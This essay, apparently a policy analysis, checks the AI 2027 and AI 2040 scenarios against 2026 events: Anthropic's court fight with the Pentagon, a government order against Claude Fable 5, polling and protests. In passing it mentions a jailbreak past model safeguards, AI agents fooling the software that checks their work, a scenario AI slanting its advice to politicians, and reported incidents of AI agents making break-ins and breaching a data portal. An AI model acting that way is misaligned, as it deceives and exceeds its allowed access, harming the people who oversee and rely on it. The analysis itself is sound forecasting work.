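| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Temporarily blocks one designation |
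| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | California district court | Rules the government's main actions unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the other designation, 2–1 |

In August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the government had gone beyond the procurement law, which did not let Hegseth order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. She found no sign that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

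Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

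The rulings fit Jackson's test fairly well. So far, the government has won where judges thought Congress had given it the power to exclude a supplier, and lost where it tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Neither outcome suggests that a president could sell one company's chips to another without a clear law.

The case also partly contradicts AI Futures Project's footnote about slow and deferential courts. The California court blocked one of the designations 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is fast for a court, but OpenBrain's research runs at 20 times normal speed in the slowdown ending, so the company would make about eleven months of algorithmic progress in that time. The appeals court was more deferential. In April it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", and it took until September to decide the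 case, long enough in AI 2027 for superintelligence to arrive before the ruling.

The evidence on the five chief executives is mixed. Amodei refused the government's terms although Anthropic said it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and the company sued within a week of receiving formal notice. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade groups. An industry might respond to a forced merger in the same way, and the Pentagon was asking for far less than that.

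Other AI companies were more willing to supply the military. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) noted that when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply the military's new internal network. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Even Anthropic kept talking to the government, and by mid-April it was discussing with the White House how agencies could use its new model, Mythos. A president could therefore expect cooperation from most AI executives, but probably not all. Those who had only agreed to sell to the military might object if the government asked for their data centres.

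### The order against Claude Fable 5

The government interfered much more directly with Anthropic's products that summer. Three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the government ordered restrictions on it over a disputed "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order was an export control, which limits what a company may supply to foreigners. But Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

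Anthropic called the action disproportionate. In comments quoted in Eastman's *U.S. Orders Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the jailbreak could help people find minor software vulnerabilities. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, ending what ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) called a "weekslong ban".

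In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) counts this episode in AI 2027's favour, writing that the scenario predicted "something like the fight over Fable". He supports this by quoting a blog post he published in April 2025, a few days after the scenario. In it he wrote that AI would frighten people with hacking before it frightened them with bioweapons, and that governments would then feel intense pressure to step in. He didn't expect full nationalisation, but thought AI companies would end up in a similar position to uranium miners.

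That was a good prediction, because hacking did become the first AI ability to prompt a drastic order from Washington, and the government used a security law without taking ownership. The scenario itself matches events less closely. In it, hacking is the ability that most interests officials in February 2027, but the Defense Department sees it as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare.

The government also acts quite differently in AI 2027. OpenBrain chooses to withhold its hacking model from the public, and the White House responds with better security and cyberattacks on China, but never takes a product off the market. In reality, officials made a leading company withdraw its best models within days of a launch, then changed their minds in less than three weeks. The scenario's White House would be reluctant to order a withdrawal because it fears that any interruption will help China.

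The order may also be less relevant to an intelligence explosion than it looks, because it affected what Anthropic's customers could use, while the dangerous work in AI 2027 takes place inside OpenBrain. An export control wouldn't necessarily stop a company from using its own model for research. Officials who wanted to slow down Agent-4 would need an order covering internal use, and the Fable episode included no such order.

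### Was the public behind any of this?

Public hostility to AI doesn't seem to have started either dispute. The Pentagon dispute began when officials wanted to use Claude in more ways than Anthropic allowed. An official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because "we need them and we need them now". People who feared AI would be unlikely to demand fewer restrictions on military surveillance and autonomous weapons.

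A wish for access explains the ultimatum better than it explains what followed. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought AI from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Trump's announcement attacked Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company", which might appeal to his supporters, but his complaint was about its politics and terms of service.

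The Pentagon's supporters give a more principled reason. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer made a related point in May, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines". This worry will grow under any president if AI becomes central to fighting wars. It resembles a fear the White House has in AI 2027, that OpenBrain's aims may diverge from those of the United States.

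The government's stated motive for restricting Fable was fear of hacking. The restrictions surprised analysts and technology experts, and Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the possibility of another motive. The earlier retaliation makes that suspicion reasonable, but the government's willingness to lift the ban so soon fits a real security concern at least as well.

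The events of 2026 therefore support the part of both scenarios in which officials act on security fears while the public has little influence. They give less support to the October 2027 section of AI 2027, in which job losses are part of the reason the White House tightens its control during a huge backlash. They also show that a government can want more control over an AI company in order to remove its safeguards, so a takeover that voters demanded to make AI safer might serve the Pentagon instead.

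## What do scenarios in which politics slows AI assume?

Politics slows AI most in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*. The United States and China agree in 2029 to hold AI back, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario assumes that the American government makes a wise decision, and the team tries to work out how everyone else would respond.

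The team doesn't expect the government to take its advice. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the scenario's six writers put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%. All five think the most likely course is Plan D, in which American companies race at nearly full speed, and put its chance at 25–50%.

### How Washington changes its mind

In 2027 companies treat AI agents as a second workforce, and Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Power is also becoming concentrated among the president and a few tech executives, according to the marketing blog SmarterX. Reporters keep asking both candidates about AI, and the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas.

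Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that several "Mythos moments" convince the government that it is losing control. The name refers to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's hacking model of April 2026. Analysts still warn that if America slows down alone, China will gain a dangerous advantage. So in 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and offers China a joint deal.

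China accepts, and the team argues at length that it would. Chinese leaders have been worrying about the same dangers, including job losses and rogue AI. They are also behind in AI, so a tie that both sides can enforce would improve their position.

The deal doesn't require trust because the owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies stop all new training runs while engineers fit devices that can detect secret training. Most other countries join by the end of the year, and research restarts in 2030 under shared rules.

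The scenario therefore explains why China consents, and critics can dispute that explanation, but it simply assumes that America makes the offer. Alexander acknowledges this, writing that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably.

The plans the team rejects show how much depends on this assumption. In Plan C, the president spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments, while Britain, India, Japan and others press for a deal. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. In Plan A, the president lets them in. The two plans diverge only in 2029, so voters have been through the same warnings and the same election in both.

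Similarly, in AI 2027, two members of a committee decide whether the story ends in a slowdown. In both scenarios, public anger makes a slowdown possible, but a handful of people choose whether it happens.

### Would the election produce the right demand?

An election about AI is one of the more believable parts of Plan A. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in 2028, although it played no part in the 2024 election. But AI could dominate the election without any candidate promising what Plan A requires.

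In August 2026, likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Midterm candidates from both parties had been quicker to embrace ideas such as a pause on new data centres. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought Vice President JD Vance might get ahead of the Democrats by backing a data-centre moratorium.

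A pause on data centres is a very different demand from Plan A. A pause protects people from a building they can see and from the effect they think it has on their electricity bills. Plan A stops training for a while, but then adds so much computing power that by 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, the Nvidia chip that companies used to train many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024.

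The team has a good safety reason for this. It would rather AI improved through bigger data centres than through better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. But this would be awkward to explain to voters who had spent years fighting data centres, because the president they elected to restrain AI would be approving far more of them.

Plan A moves some of the construction out of sight. Countries confine the fastest-growing industries to special economic zones. The United States puts new data centres in Mongolia and China puts them in Canada, where the other country could easily attack them, so whichever breaks the deal can expect to lose its chips. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

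Canadian voters could object too, however. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadians accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they are put there because Canada is a soft target. thezvi doesn't think this part of the plan is especially hard as long as the economics work out. American towns have also had economic offers, so I expect the Canadian government to find it harder than thezvi suggests.

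A candidate might also win the election with a simpler promise to take over the AI companies. A reader commenting under AI Futures Project's announcement argues that candidates competing for frightened voters would end up offering this, and that the scenario leaves it out. Plan B, in which America sabotages Chinese AI, does merge the leading companies' work into one project under the president's control, but the president does this to beat China. The team doesn't explain why a candidate would campaign on inspections and chip registers when a takeover is easier to explain to voters.

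### Keeping voters on side

A deal that lasts until 2040 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander looks to arms control for precedents. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

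The team relies mainly on money to keep support. Companies must buy permits for robots and computing power, and most of the fees go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. In the version Hamamoto read in October 2026, each adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. The employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, so the dividend replaces wages for much of the population. People outside the United States get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the team calls "a concession to political reality".

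The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the first dividend would cost about $12 trillion, or 40% of the country's GDP in 2025. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, quotes the figures behind the permits. The country may have 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs around $200,000. If companies bought all the permits in one year, they would pay $16 trillion, enough to cover the dividend.

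But permits are only worth that much while companies want more robots than the cap allows. If they wanted 70 million, there would be spare permits, so the price would collapse and most of the dividend would disappear. Doubts about the scenario's economics are therefore also doubts about its politics. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whose criticism Hamamoto summarises, finds the scenario's growth of 50% in a single year close to fantasy. With slower growth, fewer people would lose their jobs and need compensation, but the government would have far less to offer anyone who disliked the deal.

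The LessWrong reviewer supports most of the plan and thinks the dividend would ease some important political risks. The reviewer also thinks the robot cap could divide the parties, with Democrats demanding a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth. The reviewer expects that, without regulation, there would be a large shock to employment around 2031, a year before the first dividend and just as the next presidential campaign was starting.

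Voters might tolerate the deal for the money, but they and their leaders would also have to make a long series of good decisions. Alexander admits that readers may be sceptical, and says the team's "excuse" is AI forecasters. In the scenario, voters, politicians and journalists come to rely on trustworthy AI advisers that can convincingly show which policies would go well. This can't explain the 2029 decision, because the best advisers come later.

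It is also uncomfortably similar to what goes wrong in AI 2027's race ending, where politicians rely on Agent-5, which slants its advice. Plan A has better protection because research is public and dozens of companies build competing models, so someone would probably notice a slanted adviser. But voters might not listen if a rival AI contradicted their favourite one.

### Would America ever do it?

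Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". In Plan A, an alarmed president rapidly reorganises a privately owned industry. But Congress controls legislation and budgets, courts hear property claims, states influence construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. The training pause of 2029 would run into these obstacles at once. The Defense Production Act doesn't clearly let the president forbid research, so he would probably need a new law within months of taking office.

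Friedman also doubts that the two countries could agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. A deal that kept America ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can detect cheating without giving a country any reason to stay in the deal. American leaders might still give up their lead if they feared superintelligence enough, which makes the plan depend even more on the wisdom that the team assumes.

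thezvi answers the claim that America would never do it with "Not with that attitude", and tells critics to find an alternative. That is a reasonable defence of a recommendation, since a government can't adopt a plan that nobody has written. It doesn't help anyone who wants to know what will happen.

Covid gives thezvi a better argument. In January 2020 few people would have predicted vaccine mandates or months of lockdowns. Lockdowns are a stronger precedent than the emergency payments because they forced businesses to close. But people were dying, and state governors ordered most of the lockdowns using public health powers they already had. Covid shows that frightened governments will do things that had seemed impossible, but it doesn't help us predict what they will do. A government frightened by AI might sabotage China or speed up its own research.

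The LessWrong reviewer thinks, with low confidence, that warning events are roughly on track to scare governments into something like Plan A. The reviewer compares the deal to the Baruch Plan of 1946 and argues that the case against an agreement is no stronger now than it was then. But the United States and the Soviet Union didn't sign their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals until 1972, and Plan A allows about a year.

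Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests shortening the wait by having people who disagree about AI agree in advance to consider a slowdown if enough triggers occur, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept because they expect the triggers never to occur. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have ignored many earlier red lines. A law with automatic triggers would be harder to ignore, but Congress would have to pass it before most of its members were frightened.

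Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the plan before publication, calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts them. The distinction matters because, for example, critics should ask whether the Canadian data centres are wise if they are a goal, but whether Canada would agree to them if they are a prediction.

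### An election that may come too late

AI Futures Project chose 2030 as the year when AI research would become fully automated without a deal because, when the project began, Larsen thought there was a roughly even chance of this happening by then. Kokotajlo expects it sooner, and on 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance of it happening by the end of 2028. By November, the team thought it was likely to happen in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

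The winner of the 2028 election takes office in January 2029. Lifland estimates that under Plan D, getting from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over would take about a year. If that year begins in 2027, it will end before the president in Plan A can make the offer to China. The sequence of warnings, a campaign and then a deal only works if AI capable of taking over arrives after the new president takes office, and the team's latest forecasts suggest that it will arrive sooner.

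The team had already started to change the order of events, writing in August 2026 that it might be better to begin with domestic regulation and expand it into an international deal. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and leaked algorithms. The team's tentative options include a temporary pause and a rule that only models at least nine months old may automate AI research. Another option would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can see.

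Domestic rules would be much easier to achieve politically, since Congress could pass them before 2029 and they wouldn't require admitting Chinese inspectors. The five writers who gave estimates put the chance of this kind of domestic slowdown at 8–25%, higher than for Plan A. But Lifland estimates that the dangerous period from automated coding to AI capable of taking over would last only about a year and a half under domestic rules, compared with six years under Plan A.

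### War, missing data and a British backlash

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. In 2025 a trade war leads to what people call a second Great Depression, and most AI companies shut down or nearly do. Hostility to AI rises sharply, but almost nobody outside the tech world considers AI a top concern. Early in 2026 OpenBrain releases a video generator that infuriates the film industry. Calls for federal action fail because the tech industry has too many allies in government.

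Late in 2026, China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. With chips scarce and the public hostile, the president limits the share of chips OpenBrain can use for itself. By the end of 2027, AI progress has become very slow.

Public hostility contributes very little to the slowdown. People complain for about a year without result, and the president acts once there is a shortage. AI would have slowed down even if he hadn't acted, because the replacement factories take more than four years to build. The invasion is mainly an exogenous shock, although China brings it forward by a year or two because it is losing the competition for chips.

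By early December 2026, neither the depression nor the invasion had happened. The post presents the story as semi-plausible rather than most likely, so this doesn't count against Yitz as a forecaster. In the comments, a member of the AI 2027 team praised the story but complained that it ends too soon, because a chip shortage might delay AGI past 2027 but readers also need to know what happens in 2028 and 2029.

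In the Plateau, a scenario in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), AI slows for technical and financial reasons, without protests or legislation. Developers run short of training data by 2026, and AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their work. American investment stalls, and by 2027 the industry has turned to smaller, cheaper models that people can run locally. CFG drew on its own staff and on feedback sessions with outside experts, but the models of 2026 are already much more capable than the scenario assumes.

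The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in late 2023. In one of them, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses use capable but narrow AI to automate jobs, and a strong public backlash follows. The backlash is endogenous, since people who lose their jobs blame the technology that replaced them. But the scenario is a sketch for testing policies, and it doesn't include a dated law or an estimate of how much the backlash delays AI progress. In another, "AI Disappoints", progress is slow for technical and commercial reasons, much as in the Plateau.

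| Scenario | Trigger | Who responds | Delay before the response | Effect on AI | Support given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Several frightening AI incidents, then the 2028 election | US president, then China | Up to a year after the election; about three years after the real Mythos | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Detailed mechanism for China and for inspections; American decision stipulated |
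| "Optimistic" 2027 | Depression, public hostility and the loss of Taiwan's chips | US president | About a year after hostility rises; within months of the invasion | Progress slows to a crawl by late 2027; no end date | Mechanism for the chip shortage; little for the president's order |
| The Plateau | Shortage of training data | Investors and developers | About a year | No AGI; smaller and cheaper models | Staff analysis and expert feedback |
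| "AI Disrupts the Workforce" | Job losses | The public | No precise date | No specified slowdown | Mechanism and expert advice |

### Is a slowdown harder to justify than a race?

The American government's central decision is better argued in AI 2027 than in Plan A. In AI 2027, officials keep racing because they fear China, and the scenario estimates how close China is. In Plan A, the president has the same fear but overcomes it. Plan A concentrates on what would happen next, and its account of how two hostile countries could check each other's data centres is far more detailed than any of the politics in AI 2027.

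The team also treats political will as something that comes from outside the plan. When a reader discussing the launch wanted to stop researchers from sharing ideas, one of the writers at AI Futures Project was open to harsher measures "if the political will for it manifests". This is sensible for people who want a plan ready for a crisis, but it leaves the origin of that will almost as unexplained as in Yitz's story, where an invasion prompts it.

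A race scenario also depends on political will, though less obviously. If AI is the main issue in an election and most voters want it to stop, the writer has to explain how a president who carries on can resist them. Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills its members introduce. That record favours gridlock over a legislated slowdown, but also over a government-led race, which requires a lot of action. The courts, states and private owners that Friedman expects to obstruct Plan A could also obstruct AI 2027's merger, or refuse permission for the data centres that a race depends on.

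Politics delays superintelligence by about four months in AI 2027's slowdown ending and by ten years in Plan A, both from the AI Futures Project. Neither story covers an unplanned slowdown, in which towns refuse permits, states pass their own laws and companies spend years in court. Such a slowdown wouldn't require a wise president or an agreement with China. The computing power behind the largest AI has been growing about fourfold a year, and if local opposition cut that to twofold, growth that now takes one year would take two.

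## Has public opinion moved as the scenarios describe?

More Americans dislike AI than like it, as *AI 2027* predicted, but in September 2026 only about 1% named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem. That low figure doesn't contradict the scenario yet, because most of its opinion figures are for 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a net approval of −35% in July 2027, and 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem that October. The only public reaction due by now is a march of 10,000 people in Washington. *Situational Awareness* offers even less to check, since voters play almost no part in it.

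### Who names AI as the top problem?

Gallup asks each month what the country's most important problem is, but it has no category for answers about AI. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", was below 0.5% from May to July 2026 and at 1% in August and September (Gallup, 2026, *Most Important Problem*). AI Futures Project expects 4% to name AI in 2027, before the leak raises the figure to 20%.

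The technology category could overstate or understate concern about AI. It may include people worried about phones or social media, but it leaves out anyone who fears losing a job to AI and answers "unemployment". In September, 1% named unemployment or jobs and 2% named the gap between rich and poor. Even if everyone in these three categories had AI in mind, the total would be only about 4%.

The 1% figure is also imprecise because Gallup rounds its results. In a sample of 1,000 people, it could represent anywhere from 5 to 14. Concern about AI could therefore have doubled over the summer without changing the published figure, but a rise to 20% would be visible in it.

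Even if 20% of respondents named AI as the nation's top problem, it might not rank first. In September 2026 the category of government and poor leadership came first with 30%, and it had drawn at least 25% every month for a year. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reported in February that Democrats' concern about the government was near a record high. The same president is still in office in October 2027, so many of those Democrats would presumably still be unhappy. Some voters might also blame the government for letting a company build a rogue AI, and Gallup could then count their answers under government.

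Gallup's numbers do sometimes jump. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February 2026, but they had been at 19% in December, so people were returning to a familiar worry.

The war with Iran is a better comparison because it was new. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% that month to 5% in March and 8% in April. Including everyone who named war in general, the April total was at most 13%. In AI 2027, a newspaper article about an AI has a bigger effect than the war did.

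Larger shifts have happened. The share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% in October, as public attention turned to terrorism. But that shift followed the attacks of 11 September, which killed almost 3,000 people. A leaked memo might frighten people badly, but AI Futures Project would need to explain why it would move the poll more than the start of a war.

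Staff in Congress don't think voters are preoccupied with AI either. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior staffers in April. Only 6% put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% chose inflation. The figure for AI was almost the same among Democratic and Republican staffers.

### How much do Americans dislike AI?

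*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that recruited people at random. It leaves out polls of people who sign up to take surveys online because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew repeated the question with a random panel.

Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The table shows two of these surveys and the January survey by Blue Rose Research, which used online panels. The questions are shortened.

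| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, 22–25 January | 8,559 people online | Are you optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society? | 18% | 39% | −21 |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults by telephone | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% | 55% | −21 |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults on a random panel | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% | −43 |

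The Pew result is already worse than OpenBrain's net approval of −35% in AI 2027, but Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% of people chose. Only 15% are unsure about OpenBrain in the scenario, so its poll seems to have no middle answer. Quinnipiac's question is closest to that format, and its net result of −21 was 14 points better than OpenBrain's, 16 months before the date of the scenario's poll.

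Opinion could plausibly fall that far in that time. In Pew's surveys, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Young people are turning against AI especially fast. In a May 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The scenario has young people making close friends of AIs in July 2027. That could happen even as their opinion of AI worsens, since people often dislike products they use a lot.

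By contrast, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of people had a favourable view of AI in early October and 45% an unfavourable one. More than half used it every week. Someone who finds a chatbot useful might well give Navigator a favourable answer and still tell Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good. Net figures for 2026 range from −43 to +1, so a forecaster who doesn't specify the question in advance can find a poll to support almost any prediction.

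These polls also cover AI in general, whereas OpenBrain is a company. AI Futures Project started from OpenAI's net approval of −24 in spring 2025. If OpenAI's rating were falling in a straight line towards OpenBrain's −35 in July 2027, it would be about −32 now, in November 2026. Polls about AI in general can't show whether it has fallen that far, because voters may like one developer and hate another, or blame a famous company for everything they dislike about the technology. Max Harms's prediction that real AI companies would be more popular than OpenBrain therefore remains open.

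Most people seem to want AI companies to slow down, which is a milder demand than in the scenario's slowdown ending, where by March 2028 most people want AI to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about AI's scientific advances.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, offered voters a series of forced choices. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. In the web version, *The AI Safety Majority*, the 1,007 likely voters chose safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but a temporary ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. The group's wording may have favoured the regulated option, though the margins are wide. If legislators offered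 nothing, many people who now prefer standards might come to support a ban, as they do in AI 2027.

### Why do worried people rank other problems higher?

In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who expected AI to kill them would surely call it the country's most important problem, so most of these people must mean something weaker by "concerned".

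The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

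The figures also imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and prioritised AI, which is about a third of those who put AI in their top two, though rounding makes that fraction imprecise. The voters who care most about AI are therefore only slightly more likely than other people to think it will kill everyone. Many of them presumably care about jobs, children or electricity bills, so a leaked memo about a scheming AI might not address their main concern.

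Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll partly supports this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but they did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

People also expect AI to spread slowly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 64% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. But they expect it to assist with only 10% of working hours by 2030, while experts expect 80%. A voter who thinks the job losses are a decade or two away can reasonably worry more about the price of food than about AI. If the experts are right, the speed of adoption will shock the public, possibly without any leak.

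Neither party has made AI its own issue yet. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who are unhappy about AI therefore have no obvious way to vote against it, and politicians give people fewer reminders to care about it.

A partisan gap is opening in concern about AI. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap was much wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Navigator Research also found that a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. These results fit a detail in AI 2027, where the legislators who most want to stop AI after the leak come from the opposition party.

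Jain compares the situation to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. The comparison with abortion supports the AI Futures Project's belief that opinion can change suddenly after a long calm. But overturning *Roe* immediately changed what women could legally do in many states, while the leak in the scenario only gives people new information about an AI they can't use, at a time when unemployment is still within its normal range.

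Concern could also fade as people get used to AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. This seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's finding that 73% of Americans were worried about human survival, although the surveys cover different countries and ask different questions. In the AI Policy Institute's study, 74% of American voters thought AI would become a more important political issue.

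### Protests, data centres and a firebomb

The world's largest AI safety protest had drawn only about 300 people, according to the same forum post. The march in AI 2027 is more than thirty times as big. The low turnout is only weak evidence against such a march, though, because the scenario's marchers are afraid for their jobs, and a trade union could probably bring out far more people than a group worried about extinction.

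Opponents of data centres have had more success. The post describes a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data centre. Elsewhere, so many people came to town halls about data centres that officials had to hold the meetings outdoors. The Pennsylvania petition succeeded with fewer than a fifth as many people as the march on Washington in AI 2027, which draws 10,000 and changes nothing.

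The difference probably comes from what the two groups were asking for. Marchers in Washington want the president to restrain an industry he supports, and he has no deadline for answering them. A town's residents can oppose one building, at a planning meeting with a fixed date, in front of officials who need their votes. Residents can also do this without thinking AI is the country's most important problem, so Gallup's question could miss most of this opposition.

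In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds enormous data centres without facing any local opposition like the Pennsylvania petition. This is a serious omission, since local opposition is the backlash that most directly limits how much computing power a company can get. But a company that loses one site can look for another, so one cancelled project does little to slow AI. To have a larger effect, opponents would have to win in many places at once, or make every new site slower and more expensive to build.

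Opposition could grow. In the AI Policy Institute's study, 57% of likely voters supported banning a local data centre built under no AI-specific rules. That condition matters, because the option with required safeguards won all six of the study's forced choices. Some opponents might accept a data centre if the government regulated what companies did inside it, but AI safety rules would not address objections to noise or the cost of electricity.

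In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) described the attack as part of a growing public backlash. No similar attack happens in AI 2027. In that scenario, the public expresses its anger through marches and polls, employees protest, and the serious threats to OpenBrain come from spies and its own AI.

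One man's attack is weak evidence of what most Americans think, but it shows that political violence can happen before AI becomes the public's top concern, because it takes only a few extreme people. Violence could also change a scenario's later events. Companies might become more secretive about where their staff work, or governments might give them more protection and treat peaceful critics with more suspicion. AI 2027 already has OpenBrain dismissing safety sympathisers in case they leak, and an attack on an executive would give it another excuse to do so.

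### Did news of misbehaving AI cause a jump?

Between June and October 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents, including the break-ins by Anthropic's models and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. These disclosures partly test the scenario's account of the leak. If news of a misbehaving AI is enough to make people rank AI as a top problem, they should have had some effect.

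Gallup's technology category rose from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August and stayed there in September, before the October disclosures. It had also been at 1% in April, before the incidents, so the rise could easily be rounding. There was no jump to anything near 20%.

Other measures of concern also moved little or gave conflicting results. In January, 57% of people told Blue Rose Research that AI was moving too fast. YouGov found 63% in July, and an AP-NORC poll found 64% in October (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The three pollsters asked slightly different questions, so their results don't form a proper trend, but they show no sign of a surge between July and October.

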